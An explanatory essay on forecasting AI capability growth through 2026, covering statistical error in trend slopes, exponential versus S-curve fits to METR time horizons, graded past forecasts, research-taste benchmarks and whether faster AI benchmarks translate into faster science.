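| Three or more in at least one month of a year | 63% | 99% | 61% |

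A busy month is decent evidence of a faster rate if you chose the month beforehand, but much weaker evidence if you noticed it because it was busy.

November 2026 had at least three landmarks: the Riemann hypothesis, the unforced Navier–Stokes blow-up and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. But the first two were hardly independent, since they came from the same mathematician on the same day. If they count as one event, November had two. At an average rate of one landmark a month, the chance of two or more in a given month is 26%.

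### Why announcement dates are a poor clock

The formula also doesn't account for companies and researchers choosing when to announce a result, sometimes long after finding it.

| Result | When it existed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up with a smooth force | Checked in Lean by 22 August | 7 September |
| Navier–Stokes with a smooth force | Found on 5 September | 8 September |
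| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Several weeks before the announcement | Early November |
| Masullo's draft on the Riemann hypothesis | Months before the announcement | 20 November |

A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with an internal Claude model and its own software. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says that he knew about the proof several weeks before it was announced but had to keep it secret. If the proof already existed in October, counting results by announcement date puts it in the wrong month.

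One announcement can also trigger another. Buckmaster and Alpöge published early because word had reached OpenAI, OpenAI followed within hours, and news of Masullo's draft came out hours after Alpöge's proof. This rivalry bunches announcements together even if the discoveries are evenly spaced. A company that finds one result a month but publishes every three months will also appear to find nothing for two months and then three results at once.

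The date a system finished a proof is a better measure of pace, and the date its developers finished training the model is better still for measuring the model's ability. OpenAI said when its system finished the Navier–Stokes proof, but it could not say when training finished because it was still training the model when it announced the result.

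## Forecasting from a few months of change

The simplest way to forecast AI's abilities is to estimate the rate of improvement and assume it continues. With only a few months of data, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the true rate never changes.

### The error in a slope

When you fit a straight line to a set of scores, the standard error of its slope (roughly how far the estimate tends to fall from the truth) is

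standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here σ is the typical error in one score, t is a model's release date, and t̄ is the average release date. Σ adds up the squared distance of each model's release date from that average.

Suppose the time horizon really doubles every 3.6 months, or 0.278 doublings a month, and five models are released at months 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The average release date is month 6, so the squared distances from it are 36, 9, 0, 9 and 36, which add up to 90. If each score has a typical error of 0.5 doublings, or a factor of about 1.4, the standard error of the slope is 0.5/√90, or 0.053 doublings a month. The estimated slope has a 95% chance of being within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which is between 0.174 and 0.381 doublings a month. The estimated doubling time could therefore be anywhere from 2.6 months, which implies 24-fold growth over the next year, to 5.7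 months, which implies about fourfold growth.

The table repeats the calculation for other sets of models.

| Models | Time between first and last | Standard error (doublings a month) | 95% range for the apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 0.236 | 1.4 months to no growth at all |
| 5 | 12 months | 0.053 | 2.6 to 5.7 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 0.041 | 2.8 to 5.1 months |
| 5 | 24 months | 0.026 | 3.0 to 4.4 months |

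Data from two models three months apart can be consistent with zero growth even when the true growth is tenfold a year. Waiting reduces the error more than adding models does. Going from five models to ten within one year cuts the error by about a fifth, while spreading the original five over two years cuts it in half.

An error of 0.5 doublings is optimistic for the newest models. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a standard error of about 0.93 doublings. With errors that large, five models would give an apparent doubling time of anywhere from 2.1 to 11.6 months. But errors that raise or lower every model's horizon together don't affect the slope. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fitted doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, or between fivefold and 11-fold growth a year.

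### Which months to use

An interval like METR's assumes a constant rate throughout the period. If the rate changed, the choice of period can matter more than the noise. In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The table projects that horizon 400 days ahead, to the end of 2026, using the three doubling times in METR's January 2026 update.

| Models used to estimate the rate | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
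|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 22 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 44 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 120 hours |

All three forecasts start from the same model and use the same chart, yet the highest is more than five times the lowest. A long period of data gives a more precise slope but includes years when progress was slower. A short period is more current but noisier, and it may cover a burst that is about to end.

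### Exponentials and S-curves

Many things that grow exponentially at first, such as an epidemic, later slow down and level off. The usual formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the curve rises, and t₀ is the inflection point, when y reaches half the ceiling and its absolute growth begins to slow. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). When the exponential has reached a fraction x of the ceiling, the S-curve has reached x/(1 + x) of it. The table assumes an early doubling time of 3.6 months.

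| Months later | Exponential (share of ceiling) | S-curve (share of ceiling) | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 8.4 | 50% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 12 | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 15.6 | 200% | 67% | 1.6 |

When the exponential reaches 10% of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% below it. That gap is far smaller than the standard error of 0.5 doublings, so we can't tell from the scores which curve is right. The exponential doubles every year, and by the time one model's score falls two standard errors below it, the S-curve has reached half its ceiling.

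The same difficulty arises with cleaner data than we have for AI. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted logistic curves to the spread of home solar panels, then refitted them while removing the latest months one by one. The estimates were stable only when the data extended past the peak in adoption.

An S-curve is therefore most useful to a forecaster who knows the ceiling from another source. An epidemiologist can use the size of the population as the ceiling, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the longest task AI could ever complete.

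### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to estimate the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. METR had also tried an S-curve, but had put the inflection point far in the future.

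Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups measured misses. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes, so a ten-minute miss counts equally whether the true figure is one minute or two hours. As a result, the last few models largely determine their curve. Measured in minutes, the S-curve typically misses by about five and METR's exponential by about 18, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve wasn't chosen to minimise misses in minutes.

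The S-curve's more basic problem was that its ceiling was too low. The best time horizon was 92 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, so an inflection point in June implies a ceiling between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, already had a time horizon of almost five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection point. On this view, the time horizon grew steadily because reasoning models arrived just as gains from older methods were running out, and it will flatten unless another breakthrough follows. The fitted curve stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026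 and then levels off. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, so the predicted plateau hadn't arrived. Even so, past scores can't show whether the next breakthrough will come in time to prevent a plateau.

Ge and colleagues described their analysis as a plausible alternative, not an attempt at a rigorous forecast. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The events of 2026 support the cautious version better. Epoch AI ran into a similar limit when several upward-bending curves fitted about equally well.

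### How long a trend should last

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a reply to the S-curve paper, accepts that every exponential eventually levels off but denies that this helps anyone predict when. It gives examples of forecasters who kept expecting a trend to flatten right away. Year after year, official energy forecasts had solar installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. United Nations forecasters likewise kept expecting falling birth rates to level off.

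For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which says that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

s / (T + s)

AI's rapid improvement has lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. It has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

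This rule depends heavily on when you start counting. According to the post, the count should start from the last time the trend changed shape. The time horizon began growing faster in 2024, so the current rate has lasted only about two years, and the rule gives a 50% chance that it changes within the next two. That change could be a speedup or a slowdown. Lindy's law is a reasonable answer to someone who insists that AI is about to hit a ceiling, but it gives little support to a forecast that today's doubling time will hold for years.

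### Two older forecasts about mathematics

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva reached 50% that month, which they had not expected until about 2025. The benchmark was only a few months old, so they had almost no trend to extend. They also had no way to know how much it would help to train models on mathematical text and let them write out their reasoning.

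Around the end of 2021, two researchers estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Paul Christiano, who expected relatively smooth progress, said about 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt changes, said at least 16%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

Yudkowsky was closer, but one event is weak evidence about whose general view was better. If his figure was exactly 16%, the medal was twice as likely on his forecast as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should have moved to odds of 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads up to 2025. In 2024, AlphaProof solved problem 6, which Google DeepMind called the hardest that year, but the models that won gold in 2025 failed to solve that year's hardest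 problem. The wording of a forecast matters because an AI system can win gold without solving the hardest problem.

### Cotra's forecast and revision

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was about five hours in January, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of December. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

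Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours and later corrected that to 12. In March, Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

She had more evidence than a single score. Of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had written a C compiler. She also had a reason to expect faster growth on long tasks. People can usually divide a month-long project into parts, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging job. An AI that can reliably do two weeks' work might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them among many agents, although she doubted that this would work completely.

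The score itself was weak evidence, however. A steady climb from five hours in November 2025 to 24 hours at the end of 2026 passes through about 6.7 hours in early February. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was 0.84 doublings above that, which is less than the standard error of 0.93. Suppose Cotra's own uncertainty about February's level was 0.5 doublings. The usual way to combine two estimates would give the new score a weight of

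0.5² / (0.5² + 0.93²) = 0.22

The forecast would then rise by 0.22 × 0.84, or 0.19 doublings, from 24 hours to about 27. That adjusts only the level. A faster rate would raise the forecast further, but one noisy score is weak evidence of a change in rate.

By November, METR's best figure for a public model was 27 hours. This matches the adjusted forecast exactly, but by luck, since the 0.5 is an assumption. Still, Cotra's January median was within 0.2 doublings of the new figure, and her March guess was nearly two doublings above it.

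That doesn't settle the matter, because METR changed the tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes, so METR had to build longer ones. If you start instead from Opus 4.6's 12 hours on the old tasks and apply the 3.6-month doubling time, you get about 74 hours in November and 96 by the end of the year, very close to Cotra's revised guess. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of Alexander Barry's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6, gives 33 hours in November. The revision made Cotra's forecast of METR's published number worse, but nobody can tell whether it improved her forecast of performance on the old tasks.

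Her January predictions about research were less accurate than her time-horizon forecast. She predicted, for example, that AI would probably still be unable to produce top-tier theoretical research from scratch at the end of 2026. By October, OpenAI's model was settling long-open mathematical problems from a single prompt. Someone could forecast the time horizon almost correctly and still not foresee those results.

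### The METR staff poll

Around the end of 2025, METR staff answered an informal poll on the same quantity. The 12 who answered one question gave an average 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and the 10 who answered the other gave a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between those answers gives a median of about 22 hours.

The longest horizon METR had published when people discussed the poll was 2 hours 42 minutes. To reach 22 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon had to double about every 4.4 months, much faster than METR's headline rate of every seven months. One commenter objected that this was far above trend. The staff were right to expect faster growth than the old trend, and 27 hours falls between their two thresholds.

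Two questions with a dozen answers are too few to show that METR's staff forecast well. The staff were also unsure that the questions would have clear outcomes. They gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still be reporting a comparable figure, and their doubt seems reasonable given the new tasks.

### The expert panel on a Millennium problem

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a large panel of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. According to the panel's report on that round (LEAP, 2025), 277 experts took part between 18 August and 15 September 2025. They included computer scientists, people in industry, economists and think-tank researchers.

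OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. *The Order We Assumed* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a team led from Cambridge found a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean version. But the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the panel's condition on its own.

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The median expert's forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. That is better than a 50% forecast, but it doesn't reflect how early the event came, about 14 years before the deadline. If the experts thought the event was equally likely to come in any year up to 2040, a 60% total means a chance of about 4% in the first year.

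Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts explained about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so some panellists were probably much closer to the outcome than the median. But the typical expert greatly underestimated the pace of progress on this question. So did Daniel Litt, and so did the forecasters who in autumn 2026 gave only a 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year.

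Nobody can yet check that impression against the panel's forecasts for other sciences, because the same round's questions were about AI in physics, materials science and medical publications in 2030. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's first updates to an earlier question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Repeating questions should make it easier to see how quickly experts respond to new evidence.

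### Forecasts that were too fast

Others made the opposite mistake. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. The argument was that companies would greatly expand reinforcement learning and get very large training runs to work. Companies did expand reinforcement learning, but GPT-5's time horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of eight hours. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later.

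*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, included a curve on which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter pointed out that this curve put the horizon for 80% success at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, so the curve needed more than three doublings in under five months. In February 2026, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was still only somewhat more than two hours on one of the more generous analyses. Another commenter noted that models had reached 75% on a coding benchmark when the scenario had expected 85%.

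By November 2026, people were drawing opposite conclusions about the same scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of real work that models complete at OpenAI with 80% success, and found that the scenario's estimate was about 111 times too high. Estimates based on METR's chart and the ECI were 33 times too high.

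Both could be right, because one compares the speed of research and the other compares the length of tasks. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at the current pace. A company that planned its staffing from the benchmark could therefore act about a year and a half too early. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

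Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, substantially revised their forecast in response to METR's study of Anthropic. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029.

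On METR's plausible range, AI alone would have raised the rate to between 1.24 and 2.6 times the old one. That range is a very uncertain basis for moving a forecast by more than a year. But the estimate concerns the mechanism the forecast depends on, so it deserves more weight than another benchmark score would. Nobody can judge the revision until 2027.

### Assuming a fixed order

Some forecasts fail because they treat one ability as a requirement for another. Zinner writes that his newsletter's February forecast made this mistake with some of the milestones it laid out on the way to human-level AI.

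He now thinks that part of this order reflected how people happen to do research. Mathematicians normally write a proof that others can read before anyone accepts it, but the Riemann proof existed only as Lean code when checkers confirmed it. An AI system can skip steps it doesn't need. Expecting AI to follow the human order usually makes forecasts too slow, but it can also make them too fast if a forecaster assumes that an AI able to prove famous theorems can already do everything people find easier.

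### Writing a forecast that can be wrong

People who forecast too little progress mostly extended an old rate past a change in training methods or assumed that progress was about to level off. People who forecast too much extrapolated from a burst of progress or expected a planned increase in training to produce results immediately. Both groups also switched between scales without noticing. Careful forecasters make these mistakes easier to see by stating the scale, the window of data, the range, the cause of the progress and what would change their minds. The table gives an example of a forecast made in late November 2026.

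| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scale | The best public model's 50% time horizon on the tasks METR used in November 2026 |
| Window | METR's latest rate, one doubling every 3.6 months, extended for six months |
| Range | A median of 86 hours in late May 2027, with an 80% chance of 48 to 151 hours |
| Cause | Companies keep expanding reinforcement learning, and AI does a growing share of the research |
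| What would change it | No public model above 30 hours by late March 2027 |

The median comes from 27 hours doubling every 3.6 months for six months, or 6/3.6 = 1.67 times. The range combines a standard error of 0.5 doublings in the level with one of 0.4 in six months' growth. The combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or 0.64 doublings, and an 80% range extends 1.28 times that far on either side of the median. By the same method, the expected horizon in late March is about 58 hours, and the chance that it is below 30 is about 5%, so a score that low would be a good reason to revise the rate.

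The range assumes that the current pace continues, so the forecaster should give a separate probability that it won't. Lindy's law suggests about 20% over six months, if the pace has lasted two years. Knowing what drives the pace can improve that estimate. For example, companies can't keep multiplying their spending on reinforcement learning once it takes up most of their computing budget, so evidence that they are close to that point would raise the probability of a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian also found that doubling the length of a task doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty, so the doubling time could shift even if the models improve steadily.

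In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend setting such triggers in advance. In one of their examples, planners should reconsider any scenario that assumes slow progress if an AI system completes a software project of several weeks on its own. They also warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to check accuracy against, and that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Forecasters looking further ahead than that should specify how to score their forecast if the benchmark no longer works, for instance by running one model on both the old tasks and their replacements.

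## Whether faster progress on tests means faster science

A forecast of test scores helps a scientist plan only if better scores lead to faster discoveries. Most tests have checkable answers, but researchers also need judgment about what to try and what to believe. Test questions are also clearly written, unlike most of the tasks people give an assistant at work. No matter how fast an AI system works, somebody may still have to run an experiment that takes a year.

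### Work that needs judgment

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no program can score. One was designing AI evaluations, and no model produced anything METR's staff found useful. Newsroom America reports that the staff did see progress. A year earlier the designs had been "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5's were "borderline above the bar", though the bar was apparently lower than being useful to METR.

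In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers have to judge arguments whenever they have no answer key, for instance when two colleagues disagree about what a result means.

A model can excel at checkable work and still lack this kind of judgment. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

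Nobody can calculate a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above", because the labels don't show how far apart the results are. METR also has few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The evidence therefore supports Epoch AI's doubt that the speed-up in mathematics and programming is general, but it is too limited to show how much more slowly judgment is improving.

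### Choosing experiments

The *TasteVal* benchmark (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark leaves out picking problems and tests the rest on eight unpublished AI research tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts.

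They separated taste from programming skill by splitting the work between two models. The model they are testing plays the researcher, describing experiments in words but unable to run code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (a chip for AI computing) and reports the result. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the researcher has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

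Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same budget and the same coding model but no AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score / chip time the model needed to reach it

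When the expert and the model finish with different scores, the comparison uses the lower one. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2.

GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Opus 5.5 had 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it probably chose experiments better than the best expert. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and every 3.0 months afterwards (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0). That is about as fast as METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months.

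The evidence that judgment is speeding up too depends on the scale used. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring how long each took, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change of pace.

Part of the difference may come from diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a quarter of the final score after 2 hours, half after 5 and all of it after 40. A model that finishes with a quarter of the expert's score has a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05. One that finishes with half has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125, and one that matches the expert has a multiplier of 1. Doubling the score from a quarter to a half increases the multiplier by a factor of 2.5, but doubling the score again increases it by a factor of 8. Steady progress in scores would therefore look like acceleration as models approached the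 expert. Jaffe and Sherburn compare many models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result, so the effect may be smaller than in this example.

Faster general progress can't explain most of the break. Before GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. If taste had only kept up with general ability, the number of points per doubling would have stayed the same. Either taste began to improve unusually fast, or the multiplier exaggerates progress near the expert level.

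The choice affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Project's model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. A forecaster who used the final scores instead would have no speed-up to add to the model.

Other parts of the study also suggest a slower pace. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. The models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

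The best human researchers were also better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. They first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. No human submission did either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a difference between people and AI. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence on whether models can produce a new idea.

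Real research problems rarely come with a clear score, so Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both roughly halved, which would lower the level of performance without changing the rate of improvement. This is the most direct test so far of whether a rate measured on tidy tasks also holds on messy ones, but it is weak evidence because it covers only two models and four tasks.

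### AI agents inside OpenAI

Companies can also count how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. OpenAI published such figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main ones.

| Time the task would take a person | Success rate in March 2026 | Success rate in October 2026 |
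|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI's researchers were not delegating the same tasks in October as in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If researchers switched 20 of every 100 tasks from inference programming to training-run checks, the overall success rate would rise by about 11 points without any improvement in the models. The success rate could also understate improvement, if researchers trusted better agents with harder tasks.

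eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, an article about OpenAI's figures from September, reports that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. If October's 35% includes such cases, agents may have finished fewer than one in five tasks of this length without help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids the problem of changing tasks. Participants had eight working hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out only four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that better models can speed up people's work, at least on a task where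 success is measured by running time.

Other figures from OpenAI measure activity more than achievement. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. eWeek points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that more running time produces a proportional increase in science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also grown substantially.

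In a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI agreed that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. In November, its researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas that the interviewers asked about for GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

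### Naam's critique

Naam compares benchmark forecasts with real work at both Google and OpenAI. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports Naam's estimates of how long a real task agents can complete with 80% success. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google, based on the company's figures for Gemini 4, and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI.

His factor of 33 for OpenAI comes from converting a model's ECI score into a METR time horizon. For the models Google used, the same conversion gave horizons 41 times too long. For the best model on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's.

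Naam discusses three objections that critics have raised. The ECI may be the wrong index to convert from, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the real tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index matters most for the largest ratios. METR's own best figure in November was a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was between a tenth and a quarter of its horizon at 50%, depending on the analysis. If the same fractions hold for the 27-hour figure, the horizon at 80% is roughly three to six hours, which is far less than the 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison but still about 10 to 40 times as long as the real tasks.

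Anthropic's position can't explain the gap at OpenAI, because the factor of 33 compares OpenAI's models with an extrapolation for those same models. It could only mean that real horizons are longer at Anthropic. On Anthropic's own index, its strongest internal model scored about ten points above GPT-6.2 Astra, a lead equal to seven months of progress. At METR's pace, horizons would double twice in that time, from 16 minutes to about an hour.

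According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February and 26% by August. Claude can count as leading a task even when people supervise it, and the ratings come partly from Claude, so the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. METR saw more of the company's internal evidence, but redactions hide much of it from readers.

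Impossible tasks are the most interesting objection because they affect the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of ability. An agent asked to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to use data that nobody saved, will fail however good it is. If 15% of tasks are like this, even a perfect agent succeeds only 85% of the time and barely meets an 80% standard.

The table estimates time horizons from OpenAI's four success rates, with the equation METR uses. It uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale. The success rates in the lower two rows exclude the impossible tasks.

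| Assumption | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks are possible | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| All tasks are possible | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% are impossible | 50% | 1 hour 5 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes | 4.1 months |
| 15% are impossible | 80% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7.3 months |

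These estimates are rough because they rest on only two lengths of task, and the 80% horizons extend the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Even so, the top two rows give doubling times of 5 and 19 months from the same data. The agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the success curve and held back the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would have doubled in about seven months.

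Naam is therefore right about the level. Removing impossible tasks might double the real horizon of 16 minutes, but it wouldn't raise it to several hours. A company that sees METR's chart and expects an agent to finish a day's work unaided will usually be disappointed.

His argument that real horizons are also growing much more slowly is weaker, because it depends on the 80% standard and on how many tasks are impossible. At the 50% standard, OpenAI's agents improved nearly as fast as METR's trend. The ratios may also exaggerate how much improvement is still needed. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same holds for real work, a horizon could rise quickly from 16 minutes to half an hour.

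Someone measuring how fast AI is improving should exclude impossible tasks, but a laboratory head deciding how much work to hand over to AI should count them, because staff will keep making impossible requests.

### From finished tasks to discoveries

An agent that finishes more tasks doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries. In September 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT published a study of how AI is changing science. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they surveyed 637 scientists, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

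*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, reports that the scientists said AI saved them about seven hours a week. If the work of a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, a scientist can do about 1.2 times as much. But nearly nine in ten of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the AI's output, and almost half spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours doesn't already allow for checking, losing a quarter of it reduces the gain to about 1.15 times.

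About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years. 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

These are the scientists' own estimates. The survey recruited them through online panels, so it probably included too many frequent AI users. That would make the average time saved too high for scientists in general, and it might also overstate the backlogs, since people who use AI heavily have more ideas to test.

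A longer list of hypotheses is useful only if the good ones get tested. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and AI raises the supply from ten to fifty, it still tests ten. It benefits if somebody can pick a better ten from the longer list. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help choose them by scoring ideas for feasibility, novelty and expected value. He thinks many of the waiting hypotheses are worth considering, though the study didn't examine their quality. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the extra ideas may be fairly minor.

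Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

### Why experiments set the pace

A computer can check a formal proof on its own, but checking an AI model's answer in biology or materials science means doing the experiment. To check a predicted protein function, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Cells take time to grow, and researchers studying ageing in mice have to wait for the mice to age. In materials science, somebody has to make the proposed compound, which may not form under the expected conditions, and then measure its properties.

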